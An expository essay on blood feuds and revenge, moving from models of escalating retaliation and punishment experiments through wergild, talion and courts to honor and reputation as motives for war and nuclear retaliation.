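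Suppose a blow feels g times as hard as the striker meant it to, and the victim returns a share r of what he felt. Each reply is then g × r times as hard as the blow before it, so the exchange grows if g × r is more than 1 and dies out if it is less. If g = 1.4, the exchange dies out only if each victim returns less than 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what he felt. At exactly that share, each reply is as hard as the other side meant its own blow to be.

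| Share of the felt harm returned | Size of each reply compared with the last | Eighth reply (first blow = 1) | All blows added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.40 | 14.8 | no limit |
| 80% | 1.12 | 2.5 | no limit |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.85 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.06 | 3.3 |

Slight restraint does little to limit the damage. At 70% the exchange dies out, but so slowly that the two sides do 50 times the damage of the first blow before it ends, compared with 3.3 times at 50%.

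One side can also end the exchange alone by returning only a share r of the harm it feels. If the other side returns all the harm it feels, two successive blows multiply the harm by 1.4 × 1.4 × r, which is less than 1 if r is below 51%. But a family that returns half of what it thinks it has suffered will feel that it has backed down, and in an honor culture its neighbours may think so too.

Most people seem to hold back when they take revenge. The Dutch avengers rated their revenge at about half the severity of the offence, while the outsiders saw the two as equal, as if the avengers' restraint had roughly cancelled out their bias. This is only a hint, because an offence rated 6 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one rated 3, but it suggests that many feuds may persist without growing.

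In the model, people can also return harm in any amount, whereas killings come in whole numbers. The Hatfields answered one death with three within days, and then the killing mostly stopped for more than five years. If the model held exactly, the toll would have kept climbing. Many societies have fixed in advance how much an avenger may take, to try to stop each side from judging its own injuries.

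### How one mistake can trap two fair players

Even two people who judge every act accurately can get stuck in a feud. Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, had pairs of students play a game in which each earned €0.60 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned €0.80 and the other lost €0.20. If Ann and Bob play this game many times and both use tit for tat, each copies the other's last move.

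Ann and Bob each copy the other's last move, and they cooperate until Ann defects by mistake. In the next round Bob defects and Ann cooperates, in the round after that they swap, and they go on alternating indefinitely. Each averages (0.80 − 0.20) / 2 = €0.30 a round, half of what they earned before. Each retaliation is the same size as the last, and each player can point to the defection that provoked it.

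Another mistake is equally likely to end the feud or make it worse. If Ann cooperates when she should have defected, both go back to cooperating. If Bob defects when he should have cooperated, both go on defecting and earn nothing until someone makes another mistake. If the game lasts long enough, Ann and Bob spend a quarter of their time both cooperating, half taking turns to defect and a quarter both defecting. These proportions are the same however rare mistakes are, because rarer mistakes start fewer feuds but also end fewer.

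A generous version of tit for tat ends cycles of retaliation by sometimes letting a defection pass. If Ann and Bob each forgive one defection in three at random, a mistake leads on average to two further defections before they cooperate again. Forgiving more often would end the retaliation sooner, but with these payoffs cheating becomes profitable if the victim forgives more than three quarters of the time. Against a player who forgives a third of the time, someone who always defects averages a third of €0.80, or about €0.27, compared with €0.60 from cooperating.

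In a contrite version of tit-for-tat, the player who made the mistake accepts the punishment. Ann defects by accident, Bob defects in return, and Ann then cooperates because she knows she was at fault. Bob has no further complaint, so the conflict stops after one retaliation. Victims in the forgiveness studies responded in much the same way to offenders who apologized and made amends.

Contrition works only if both players agree about who was at fault. Suppose Ann cooperates but Bob mistakenly thinks she defected. He punishes her and believes he is justified. Ann knows she did nothing wrong, so she punishes him back. Now both think they are the victim, neither feels contrite, and they take turns punishing each other as before. The magnitude gap tends to produce this situation. Generosity is more robust here because a generous player doesn't need to know who started it.

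### Vendettas in the laboratory

In most experiments on punishment, the person punished cannot retaliate. Fehl and colleagues allowed retaliation in a second game, with 96 students in groups of four. Each student could put €1 into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the four. Five rounds of punishment followed, in which every €0.10 a student spent took €0.30 from the target. Students could see who had punished whom, so they could retaliate. They played three times, with new partners each time.

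At first, students mainly punished those who had contributed nothing. In later rounds, the best predictor of whom they punished was who had just punished them, and larger fines drew larger fines in return. About 80% of the students who punished anyone in the first game did so at least partly in retaliation, compared with 58% in the second game and 42% in the third. Prolonged exchanges were most common when the first punishment was unjustified or ambiguous.

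Such exchanges are costly even when the fines look modest. If two students each spend €0.30 to punish the other, each loses that €0.30 plus a €0.90 fine. Together they lose €2.40, as much as a group of four gains in total when everyone contributes.

Contributions nevertheless rose from 48% to 72% over the three games. Some students also avoided starting a feud by punishing in the last round, when nobody could reply. After the first game they could guess that there would be five rounds of punishment, and about ten students in each later game spent heavily in the fifth. Families in a feud can't do this, because there is no last round until one side is gone.

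The pairs in the prisoner's dilemma rarely punished each other and had few vendettas. Fehl and colleagues attribute this to the difference between pairs and groups, since a player in a pair can respond to a defector simply by defecting. But a student in a pair had to spend €0.50 to punish at all, compared with as little as €0.10 in a group, so the cost may explain part of the difference. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) also found that punishment didn't help pairs. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and punishing them sometimes made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

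In another two-player experiment, each player began with some chance of winning a prize. Vendettas led to the worst possible outcome for the pair in two thirds of cases, even though attacking brought no immediate gain. Players were less aggressive when the rules allowed a cooling-off period.

Other experiments found that people anticipate feuds and avoid them. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, let participants in a similar group game keep punishing each other for as long as they wanted to and could afford it. According to Fehl and colleagues, only about 7% of the groups went on long enough for a vendetta to be possible. The rest avoided this by punishing less. When a feud could stretch over several periods, participants punished selfish behaviour much less, and cooperation and earnings gradually fell below those of groups where nobody could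 avenge a punishment. In a follow-up, Engelmann and Nikiforakis found that punishment raised earnings when its targets could not retaliate, but found no such benefit over time when they could.

Fear of a feud can deter both unprovoked attacks and the punishment of bad behavior. *Pointless vendettas* (2009) describes a game in which members of two groups could pay to reduce the other group's earnings, with nothing to gain from it. They did so only 13% of the time, apparently because they feared retaliation. In Nikiforakis and Engelmann's game, however, the same fear kept victims from punishing people who had behaved badly. A vengeful person would punish them anyway, but is also the most likely to end up in a feud.

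### When any relative will do

The 1888 attack on the McCoy cabin killed a son and daughter of Randolph McCoy, neither of whom had killed Ellison Hatfield. The attackers probably wanted more than revenge, since Randolph could testify against them in court. But many feuding societies accept collective liability, under which avengers may kill any member of a group for what another member did. Yanomamö raiders did this when they could not find the man they wanted.

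Taking revenge on a killer's relatives has some logic as a deterrent. A killer can hide, but his whole family can't, and relatives who may die for his temper have good reason to restrain him. If they fail, though, he is safer than he would be if avengers went after him alone. If avengers pick a victim at random from a family of 20 men, the killer has a 5% chance of dying, and there is a 95% chance that one of his relatives dies instead.

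Collective liability also makes peace harder to keep, because anyone can break it. Suppose two families of 20 men agree on a truce, and each man has a 2% chance of losing his temper and attacking someone from the other family in a given year. The chance that all 40 keep the peace for a year is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Under collective liability, one man's attack puts all the others back in danger, whereas it could remain a private matter if each family blamed only the attacker.

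Killing a relative in the killer's place also widens the magnitude gap. The avengers see a killer's brother as a fair substitute, but the brother's wife and children know that he hurt nobody, so they see his death as an unprovoked murder and have a stronger grievance than if the killer himself had died. This may be one reason gang murders in Chicago led to lasting conflicts.

Scientific American's *Misdirected Vengeance Can Still Feel Just* reports research in which people found revenge on someone other than the wrongdoer more satisfying if the two seemed to belong to the same close group. Arne Sjöström, one of the researchers, suggests that cycles of revenge might be easier to break if each side learned to see the other as a collection of different people. Courts similarly treat members of a group as individuals when they try them by name. After the attack on the cabin, Kentucky tried several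 of the Hatfields' men, hanged one in 1890 and sent others to prison, and the killings between the families soon ended.

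## How have societies kept private revenge within limits?

Kentucky could try and punish the Hatfields' men because it had courts, prisons and a gallows. Many societies have had none of these, yet they seldom let feuds run until one family was dead. Some limited what an avenger could take, which stopped reprisals from growing. Some arranged payments in place of revenge, which gave both sides a way to end the feud. States later took over punishment from families, and their courts made it unnecessary to look dangerous in order to be safe.

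### An eye and no more than an eye

In Genesis, Lamech, a descendant of Cain, boasts that he has killed a man for wounding him and that his vengeance will be seventy-sevenfold. "An eye for an eye" is restrained by comparison. This rule, which lawyers call lex talionis or talion, meaning retaliation in kind, appears in Exodus and in the laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon in the eighteenth century BC. It supports a victim's claim to retaliation as well as limiting it, so victims know what they may claim and everyone else knows what to expect.

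As described earlier, retaliation can escalate when each side returns as much harm as it felt it suffered. Talion, the rule of "an eye for an eye", bases retaliation on the injury itself, however much it hurt. If each side takes exactly what it lost, retaliation stops escalating, but two families could still retaliate indefinitely unless everyone agrees that the first retaliation settles the matter.

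Limits on revenge are fragile when no judge can declare a feud closed. Miller shows in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* that in medieval Iceland nobody could get even without doing more harm than they had suffered. People quoted in the Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024), which British officials use when deciding asylum claims, say the same of Albanian blood feuds. Elona Prroj, a pastor whose husband died in a feud in 2010, said that in 90% of cases avengers pass over the killer and choose the youngest and best man in his family, to cause the most pain.

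Talion also leaves open whose eye counts as equal. Under Hammurabi's laws, a man loses an eye for blinding another only when both are of the upper class. Blinding a commoner costs one mina of silver (about half a kilogram), and blinding a slave costs half the slave's price. If a badly built house collapses and kills the owner's son, the builder's son must die, but Deuteronomy forbids executing children for their fathers' crimes.

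The Islamic law of retaliation, qisas, allows a murdered person's heirs to demand the killer's life, but the Quran forbids them to exceed the limit. It also lets them accept payment and treats forgiveness as an act of charity. In some states that apply qisas, such as Iran, a state court holds the trial and the family chooses between death, payment and pardon.

The rabbis of the Talmud argued that "an eye for an eye" in Exodus must mean monetary compensation, because one man's eye may be larger than another's and taking one for the other would not be equal.

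### The price of a life

Germanic peoples in early medieval Europe set such payments out in detail. The price of a life was the wergild, or "man-price". The laws of King Æthelberht of Kent, from around the year 600, include these:

| Injury | Payment in shillings |
|---|---|
| Killing a free man | 100 |
| Putting out an eye | 50 |
| Cutting off a foot | 50 |
| Cutting off a thumb | 20 |
| Cutting off an ear | 12 |
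| Knocking out a front tooth | 6 |

Rank mattered here too. The Salic law of the Franks charged 200 gold coins for killing a free Frank and 600 if he was in the king's service. In Sweden and Finland, where families went on settling killings privately well into the early modern period, the payment often came close to the price of a medium-sized farmhouse, according to Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021), in *Hard numbers?*

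Diya, the Islamic payment for a killing, was traditionally 100 camels for a free man. In 2011 Saudi Arabia set it at 300,000 riyals (about $80,000) for an accidental killing and 400,000 riyals (about $107,000) for a deliberate one. A family that can insist on execution may hold out for much more.

Revenge leaves both sides poorer, whereas a payment moves wealth from one to the other. In Friedman and Singh's trust game, a truster with vengefulness v = 2 gives up 2 units to inflict a loss of 4 on the partner who betrayed her. Suppose he offers to pay her instead, and each unit he pays pleases her as much as a unit of harm would, besides making her richer. By their formula, she prefers any payment above about 0.93 to taking revenge, and he prefers any payment below 4 to suffering it. That range is wide, and people bargaining over a dead brother may never agree on a figure, so a known tariff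 helps by setting the amount in advance.

The tariff must also be high enough to deter. Betrayal earns the partner 1 more than keeping his word, so if he had to pay less than 1, he would still gain by cheating. A rich man may regard a fixed price as permission to kill. Without a court to collect the money, the partner has no reason to pay unless he fears the truster's revenge.

### Taking the money without looking weak

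A family that accepts payment ends one feud but may invite the next attack. Families too weak to fight would also take the money, so outsiders can't tell whether a family settled out of generosity or fear. Pastor Prroj told the Home Office that people call a man brave if he takes revenge and a coward if he forgives. She also described funerals at which the men gather around the coffin, swear revenge and choose the youngest male to carry it out. The oath works like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, because anyone who settles afterwards breaks his word in front of the people whose opinion matters most to him.

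Mediators help by giving a victim's family someone other than the enemy to yield to. According to Byock's *Viking Age Iceland* (2024), Icelandic farmers and chieftains who wanted a compromise stood behind the arbitrator, and people across the island recognized a common standard of compensation. A family could therefore accept the usual sum at the request of powerful neighbours without accepting too little for its dead. Among Pashtuns, the custom of nanawate has a similar effect. PenPK's *Nanawate* describes a case in Bajaur, in north-western Pakistan, in which village elders and a religious scholar asked a victim's family to forgive "for the sake of Allah". The family agreed, and could see forgiving as an act of piety.

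Public compensation shows onlookers which side admits fault and how much it gives up. Science News' *In New Guinea, peace comes with a price* reports that among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, the offender's clan hands over pigs to the victim's clan in front of everyone. The offender's clan therefore appears to have lost, and the victims get the admission that avengers in Gollwitzer's raffle experiment needed before they felt satisfied. Because the whole clan pays, every member also has a reason to restrain its hotheads.

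Elders sometimes order violence instead of preventing it. According to Canopy Forum's *Jirgas*, in May 2025 a jirga, or council of elders, in the Pakistani province of Balochistan ordered the killing of a woman and her alleged partner to restore her family's honor, and her brother shot her.

### A threat that belongs to the state

Courts shift the threat of punishment from the victim to the state. The farmer could not credibly threaten a $2,000 lawsuit over $500 of wheat. A public prosecutor can make a credible threat because he doesn't pay the cost himself and, like Schelling's insurance company, has later cases to consider. His threat protects a mild farmer as well as a fierce one. Public prosecution also makes counter-revenge harder, since a convict's relatives would have to fight the state.

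For centuries, European courts mostly supervised private settlements. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) describes a butcher in fourteenth-century Zurich who stabbed another butcher to death for insulting his family. The judges ruled it an "honorable manslaughter". The killer paid the victim's family and went on living a respectable life. Between the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges and rulers on the continent took such cases away from families and began to punish killers as criminals.

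In the trust game with a sheriff, players don't need a taste for revenge if the sheriff catches more than half of betrayers. Medieval sheriffs fell well short of that. Most killers in fourteenth-century London, Oxford and York went unpunished, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England’s murder hot spots revealed in new ‘killer map’* (2025). Harsher penalties could in theory make up for a low chance of being caught, but courts were often lenient when a man killed in defence of his honor.

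### Did killing decline because of courts?

Eisner collected about 390 local estimates of homicide rates for the period before modern statistics, from more than 90 publications, and combined them with national figures. The table gives the average number of killings per 100,000 people each year. From the seventeenth century on, the English and Italian figures cover only part of each century.

| Century | Europe | England | Italy |
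|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th | 32 | 23 | 56 |
| 16th | 19 | 7 | 47 |
| 17th | 11 | 6 | 32 |
| 18th | 3.2 | 2 | 12 |
| 19th | 2.6 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 20th | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The decline roughly coincides with the growth of states, but Eisner doubts that state power alone explains it. Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 inhabitants and still could not suppress everyday violence. Killing also fell early in the Low Countries, which had no strong central government, and in England, which had few armed men to enforce the law. Eisner suspects that trust in the state mattered more than its power to coerce. That fits the theory of deterrence, because people can safely stop defending themselves only if they and their enemies expect the authorities to act.

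Schwerhoff and colleagues argue that historians have not shown a long-term decline in homicide. Early records are patchy, and researchers tend to trust the highest figures. A famous estimate of 110 killings a year per 100,000 people in fourteenth-century Oxford comes from only four years of records, after the historian who made it discarded two years with fewer killings as incomplete. Oxford had about 6,000 people, so the rate represents six or seven deaths a year. Population figures are just as unreliable. A newer estimate of Hertfordshire's population lowers its early seventeenth-century rate from 17.4 to 3.6.

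Eisner argues in his defence that early records should be missing some killings, so the true decline would be larger. In Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten led to a suspect in court. But missing records don't justify dropping low figures, and they don't correct wrong population counts.

The critics' own figures, taken from Cologne's register of violent deaths, show a homicide rate between 7 and 13 per 100,000 people a year from 1468 to 1718. Germany and Switzerland averaged 1.2 in the late twentieth century. Modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of their wounds, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. Killing therefore very likely did decline, though perhaps later and by less than Eisner's averages suggest. The timing weakens the case for crediting the courts, because private settlements had become unusual in Germany by 1600, yet Cologne was about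 as deadly a century later.

### Guns, pigs and courts in Papua New Guinea

Around 1990, the Enga began to use shotguns and M-16 rifles in wars between clans, and young men aged about 17 to 28 took control of the fighting. Culotta (2012), in *Turning from war to peace in Papua New Guinea*, reports that about 500 wars between 1991 and 2010 killed about 1% of the population. The Enga then asked their elders to adapt old peacemaking customs. Around 2005, village courts began to settle offences with compensation, and by 2011 few clans were still at war.

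*Toward peace* (2012), by the anthropologist Polly Wiessner and the lawyer Nitze Pupu, documents the change with data on 501 wars and 129 customary court sessions. Wiessner told the University of Utah, in *How tribal courts can end war*, that the Enga system rests on restoring respect, accepting responsibility and paying compensation. In a Western court, she said, the offender often accepts no responsibility and "the victim gets nothing". She conceded that Western courts are better at removing offenders from the community.

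It is hard to know how much credit the courts deserve. Live Science's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare* also mentions the influence of the churches and a court service, OMS, whose magistrates now had mobile phones and better vehicles. OMS resolved 98% of its cases in 2011 without fines or jail. War had also exhausted and impoverished people, Culotta wrote in an article quoted by IIRP, an institute that promotes restorative justice. Exhaustion might have ended many of the wars anyway, but compensation gave tired enemies a way to stop without appearing to surrender, which they still needed.

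The peace did not last everywhere. In February 2024 gunmen killed dozens of people in an ambush during clan fighting in Enga province.

### Where blood revenge survives

In northern Albania, blood feuds follow the Kanun, a body of customary law that also limits them. Tradition exempts women and children, and avengers may not enter a man's house. Men at risk therefore shut themselves in at home, sometimes for decades. When an uncle of Pastor Prroj's husband killed a man, 25 men of the family shut themselves in. After the other family killed her husband, the remaining 24 could come out.

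Albanian police counted 45 suspected blood-feud murders in 1998, 5 in 2005 and 2 in 2022. In 2013 a new law set a penalty of 30 years to life for such killings. A prosecutor in the northern city of Shkodër told the UK Home Office that the law had reduced them, but had also led defence lawyers to hide the motive. The law can't explain most of the fall, which came before 2013, and some of the later decline may be due to feud killings being recorded as other murders.

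Counts of the families involved differ even more. A teacher who went door to door in 2017 found 591, while the police database listed 75 in 2021. *Albanian blood feuds*, by British barristers at Garden Court Chambers, argues that the police figures are incomplete because families hide feuds from the authorities. Other sources exaggerate. One Albanian organisation issued letters confirming feuds, but a British tribunal found the organisation "wholly unreliable".

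Killings sometimes continue after the courts have acted. In July 2026 a man was shot dead near Shkodër, in northern Albania, in suspected revenge for the killing of a 20-year-old in February 2025. A relative of the dead man said that a member of their family was already in prison over the earlier killing, according to Telegrafi's *Vrasja në Shkodër, dyshohet gjakmarrje* (2026). In September gunmen killed a 65-year-old in the district of Mirditë whose brother had been shot dead three years earlier, soon after leaving prison. Police are looking into a decades-old feud but have not confirmed a motive, according to Albanian Daily News' *65-Year-Old Man Shot Dead in Northern Albania* (2026).

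Pakistan merged its tribal areas into the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in 2018, partly to introduce uniform law (Zaidi 2025, *Policing the Tribal Areas of Pakistan*). Feuds persist in the province. Police identified more than 130 in one division of Peshawar, the provincial capital, according to The News International's *Blood feuds in KP claiming more lives than terrorism*. Across the border in the Afghan province of Khost, Akram finds in *Breaking the Cycle of Centuries-old Violence* that feuds seem to be declining as people's values change.

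Chaudhary argues in *Blood Revenge, Pushtoons and Islam in Chilas, Gilgit-Baltistan* that development in one mountain district of Pakistan may at first raise the murder rate, by bringing in Kalashnikovs, and only later end the feuds. The Enga had a similar experience with guns.

### Does law replace vengefulness or redirect it?

Courts can suppress revenge without removing the desire for it. In Albania, Enver Hoxha's communist government banned the Kanun, and more than four decades of strict rule suppressed feuds, but they came back after 1991. In 1997 the state lost control of much of the country and crowds looted army weapons, and the 45 suspected feud murders came a year later. The trust game with a sheriff predicts this persistence, because vengefulness fades only slowly under good policing.

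Over a longer period, the desire for revenge may weaken. Medieval Europeans often took insults to court and won heavy fines, so the law at first gave them another way to defend their honor. Eisner reports that insults began to cause much less alarm in northern Europe from about the mid-seventeenth century. He does not credit the courts alone, since Protestantism and a stronger sense of individual responsibility spread at the same time.

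Prison does not deter all Albanians who still hold to the older values. A UNICEF official told the Home Office that some are willing to go to prison to restore their family's honor. Criminal gangs, which can't take their disputes to court, use the idea of the blood feud to frighten rivals. But they avoid recruiting men from feuding families because they don't want to be drawn into the feud.

Courts are supposed to replace private revenge, but they also rely on some of the anger behind it. A victim who gains nothing material from a conviction may report the crime or testify mainly because he wants the offender to suffer. If he would rather deal with the offender himself, the prosecutor may never hear of the case. An Albanian child-protection official said that her agency can do nothing for children confined by a feud unless the family reports the threat, and many families don't.

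## Do states go to war for honor and revenge?

No court can force a powerful state to obey. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between governments that accept its authority, and it has no police. Governments are therefore much like herders who live far from a sheriff, and many have reasoned as herders do. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1785 that "an insult unpunished is the parent of many others". Sixteen years later, as president, he sent warships against the North African pirate states that were demanding tribute.

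States themselves, however, do not have emotions. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues in E-International Relations' *Why Nations Fight*, a summary of his 2010 book of the same name, that the people who run a state or identify with it do, and that they feel better about themselves when their country wins. If the theory of vengeful commitment applies to war, it must work through these people.

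### Counting the motives for war

The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that honor, fear and interest led Athens to hold on to its empire. Lebow tried to measure how much each kind of motive matters. He classified the motives of the side that started each of 94 wars since 1648 that involved a great power or a rising one. Some wars had more than one motive, so he counted 107 motives in total.

| Motive | Times counted | Share |
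|---|---|---|
| Standing (rank among states) | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

On this count, standing and revenge together account for about two thirds of the motives, and greed for very few. But the result depends on one scholar's judgement of what leaders wanted. A king may fight for standing as a means to security, because other kings leave a high-ranking state alone. The count also leaves out any wars that fear of vengeful enemies prevented.

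### Reputation, status and face

The question is hard partly because people use "honor" to mean several things. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth separate these meanings in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (2014), drawing partly on Barry O'Neill's *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reputation | What others believe about a state because of its past behaviour |
| Reputation for resolve | A belief that it is unlikely to back down in a certain kind of dispute |
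| Status | Its place in a ranking that governs who gives way to whom |
| Prestige | A belief that everyone thinks everyone sees some good quality in it |
| Face | What people expect about how much deference others will show it |

A reputation for resolve is the closest to the farmer's temper, since it can deter an attack. Two countries can both have such a reputation. Status is relative, so one state can rise only if at least one other falls, as when two countries compete to be the leading power in a region.

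Prestige and face depend on what people think other people think. An ambassador may let an insult pass if an official makes it in a private office, but ignoring the same insult made on television does far more damage, because every government knows that every other government saw it. O'Neill's distinction helps explain why governments care so much about whether an attack is public, and why secret sabotage often goes unanswered.

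Honor also links different kinds of reputation. In many cultures, a man who breaks a promise loses honor, and people then doubt his courage too. A government may fight to keep a promise it regrets because it worries that breaking it would cast doubt on its other promises. President Lyndon Johnson said of the Vietnam War that "our national honor is at stake", and argued that abandoning South Vietnam would dishonor America's commitments to dozens of allies.

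### Leaders who can't back down at home

A leader can commit himself much as Schelling's house buyer did. The political scientist James Fearon suggested in 1994 that voters and rivals at home punish a leader who backs down from a foreign enemy. Making a threat in public therefore makes retreat more painful for the leader and the threat more believable.

Survey experiments by Michael Tomz partly support this, since people disapproved of an imaginary president who made a threat and then dropped it. The historical evidence is weaker. Dafoe and colleagues cite two sets of case studies in which leaders rarely made clear threats and the public cared less about whether a leader kept his word than about the policy itself and the country's honor. Dafoe argues that voters punish any retreat that humiliates the country, whether or not the leader made an explicit threat. If so, the commitment comes from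 the public's sense of honor and may bind a leader who never chose it.

### Presidents from the South

It is hard to test whether honor changes what leaders do, because leaders who care about honor usually run different countries from those who don't. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) avoids this problem by comparing American presidents raised in the South with those raised elsewhere. About a third of presidents grew up in the South, where the homicide records and laboratory experiments with insults suggest that people care more about answering an affront.

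Dafoe and Caughey began with a model of a crisis. One side makes a threat, the other backs down or uses force, and the first then backs down or fights. Once the threat is public, whoever backs down loses reputation. If the prize is worth 10 and each side has an even chance of winning it, fighting is worth 5 minus the cost of the war. A leader who would lose 1 by backing down therefore fights if the war costs less than 6, while one who would lose 4 fights if it costs less than 9.

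The model gives no firm prediction about how often leaders who care more about their reputation will get into crises. Such a leader dreads backing down, so he is less likely to bluff, but he can also expect his rivals to give way more often, which makes threats more tempting. The model does predict that once a crisis has begun, these leaders will use force more often, hold out longer and win more often.

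The data fit these predictions. According to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*, the study covered 36 presidents, 11 of them Southern, and 215 disputes from 1816 to 2010, each between the United States and one other country and involving at least a threat or show of force. Under Southern presidents, the United States was twice as likely to use force and three times as likely to win, and the disputes lasted twice as long on average.

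These differences are large, but they come from only 36 presidents, and disputes under the same president aren't independent of each other. Dafoe and Caughey therefore shuffled the labels "Southern" and "non-Southern" among the presidents at random to see how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%. In an earlier version of the analysis, which ended in 2001, it was about 3%. It was typically about 7% when they paired each Southerner with a similar non-Southerner, such as Johnson with John F. Kennedy, and tried different definitions and samples.

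Chance played some part in who became president, since three of the 11 Southerners, including Johnson, took office when a predecessor died. But five of the 11 served before the Civil War, when many Southern politicians wanted new land for slavery. That could have made a president such as James Polk, who went to war with Mexico, fight harder regardless of how he felt about honor.

The results also provide little evidence of deterrence. In the earlier data, Southern and other presidents got into disputes at about the same rate, roughly 1.6 a year. If foreign governments feared Southerners, one might expect fewer disputes under Southern presidents. Cao and colleagues found much the same among herding peoples, who were no more likely to start a conflict but more likely to prolong it. Perhaps foreign governments didn't know that a president's childhood mattered, in which case Southern honor could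 not have deterred them as a commitment device.

### Vengeful voters

Leaders also need public support. Stein (2015) argues in *War and Revenge* that citizens' attitudes toward revenge explain why some democracies start more conflicts than others. Where more people believe that wrongdoers should suffer, a leader can more easily win support for a war by presenting the enemy as deserving punishment.

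No survey has measured vengefulness in every democracy over many decades, so Stein used the death penalty as a proxy for it. Democracies that had kept the death penalty longer were significantly more likely to start conflicts.

The death penalty is a rough stand-in for vengefulness, since its supporters may want retribution rather than revenge. Dangerous neighbours might also lead countries both to keep harsh laws and to fight more often. The theory that revenge deters attacks predicts that vengeful countries will hit back, but Stein measured which countries started conflicts. A government may see its first strike as an answer to an earlier injury, though nearly everyone in a feud sees their own attacks that way. If Stein is right, a vengeful public may do more to help leaders start wars than to deter enemies.

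### Countries that feel slighted

Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) tested a different motive for war, a country's dissatisfaction at receiving less respect than its power would normally bring. He expanded the argument in his book *Fighting for Status* (2017).

Respect is hard to measure directly, so Renshon looked at where governments sent diplomats. Governments can't afford embassies everywhere, and they tend to put them in countries they consider important. He gave more weight to diplomats from countries that themselves receive many, so in 1817 a British envoy counted for more than a Swedish one. He then compared each country's standing with its military and economic power. A country that ranks third among its peers in power but seventh in standing has a status deficit.

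Countries compare themselves with their peers rather than with the whole world. China is more likely to measure itself against the United States than against Belize. Renshon used diplomatic ties to work out which countries belong together, and found that a status deficit within such a group mattered most. Countries with larger deficits were more likely to start both wars and lesser military disputes. Starting a conflict, and winning it, also raised a country's standing over the next five and ten years.

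If this is right, a slighted country has a practical reason to fight, because violence can win it the respect it wants. But embassies may reflect something besides respect. Governments want diplomats in a country that has just won a war, even one they despise, because they need to know what it will do next. Earlier attempts to link war to status deficits gave inconsistent results, though Dafoe and colleagues cite other recent work with findings similar to Renshon's. In one study, countries with more status than their power warranted were less likely to join other countries' conflicts than countries with too little status.

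The countries Renshon studies may go to war for status without taking revenge on anyone. A government that wants a higher rank may attack a convenient neighbour that has never insulted it, and the neighbour could not have prevented the attack by behaving better. Wars for status are therefore a poor example of deterrence, even if the leaders who start them talk constantly about honor.

### Does anyone remember who backed down?

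Fighting for a reputation makes sense only if other governments take notice. Several scholars have looked for evidence that they do and found surprisingly little.

Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He found that people did not consistently use another country's past behaviour to predict what it would do next, and that their interpretation of that behaviour depended on what they already believed about the country. Ted Hopf studied Soviet officials' reactions to American behaviour in various crises and found no sign that it changed their view of American credibility. Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in 2005. In the crises he studied, leaders judged a threat by whether the other side had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want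 to, and hardly mentioned whether it had kept its word before.

If the sceptics are right, honor misleads governments, and leaders who fight to protect their credibility sacrifice lives for something that exists only in their own minds. Even the sceptics agree that leaders care intensely about their credibility.

Dafoe and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, all three scholars relied on records of what officials said during or after crises, and officials have little reason to tell each other what they all already know. If a whole cabinet believes that a rival never backs down, its minutes may not mention the rival's reputation. Second, a study of crises, like a record of fights among herders, leaves out the attacks that reputation prevented. The governments that attack anyway are either unusually determined or unimpressed by their rival's record, so their papers will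 make reputation look unimportant.

War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* adds that reputation should matter most before a crisis starts, when a government has little else to go on because asking its rival directly would give away its plans. Once the crisis is under way, it can learn more from watching the rival's troops and diplomats than from events of ten years ago. The article's example is Nicanor Costa Méndez, Argentina's foreign minister in 1982. Speaking about the Falklands War, he pointed to a long British record that began with the Suez Crisis of 1956, in which Britain invaded Egypt and then withdrew under American pressure.

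Pinker used the Falklands War as an example of wasteful revenge, but the Argentine minister's remark suggests that Argentina may have invaded partly because Britain seemed unlikely to fight. If so, a stronger reputation for fighting wasteful wars might have deterred the invasion. One minister's remark is thin evidence, though, since a government that wants to invade will look for reasons to think it will succeed.

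Some evidence also suggests that governments protect their reputations when doing so is useful. According to Dafoe and colleagues, Todd Sechser found that states are more likely to resist threats from countries they expect to face again, such as neighbours, strong military powers and habitual aggressors. Barbara Walter found that governments have more reason to refuse separatists' demands when many other groups might then make demands too. Leaders also seem to fight harder early in their terms, when they have a reputation to make and time to benefit from it. This behaviour looks more like the calculated protection of reputation that Schelling described than the anger that Frank described.

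Dafoe and colleagues think it is largely futile to argue about whether leaders value honor for itself or for its benefits, because the two motives are so entangled. That may be true of most crises, because there will always be another dispute in which a reputation could help, but it is less true of nuclear war, after which there may be no other dispute.

### Revenge after a nuclear attack

Suppose one country destroys another's cities and most of its army in a surprise nuclear attack. The victim still has missiles on submarines. If the surviving commanders fire them, they will kill millions of people and save nobody, and they may provoke a second attack on the survivors. Leaders who cared only about their own people's welfare would not fire. An attacker who expected this would have no reason to fear retaliation.

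Nuclear powers have tried to solve this problem with machinery. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on the order to launch if an attack had killed the leadership. Unlike the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, it left the final decision to people in a bunker. But the Soviets kept it secret, as they did in the film, which weakened it as a deterrent.

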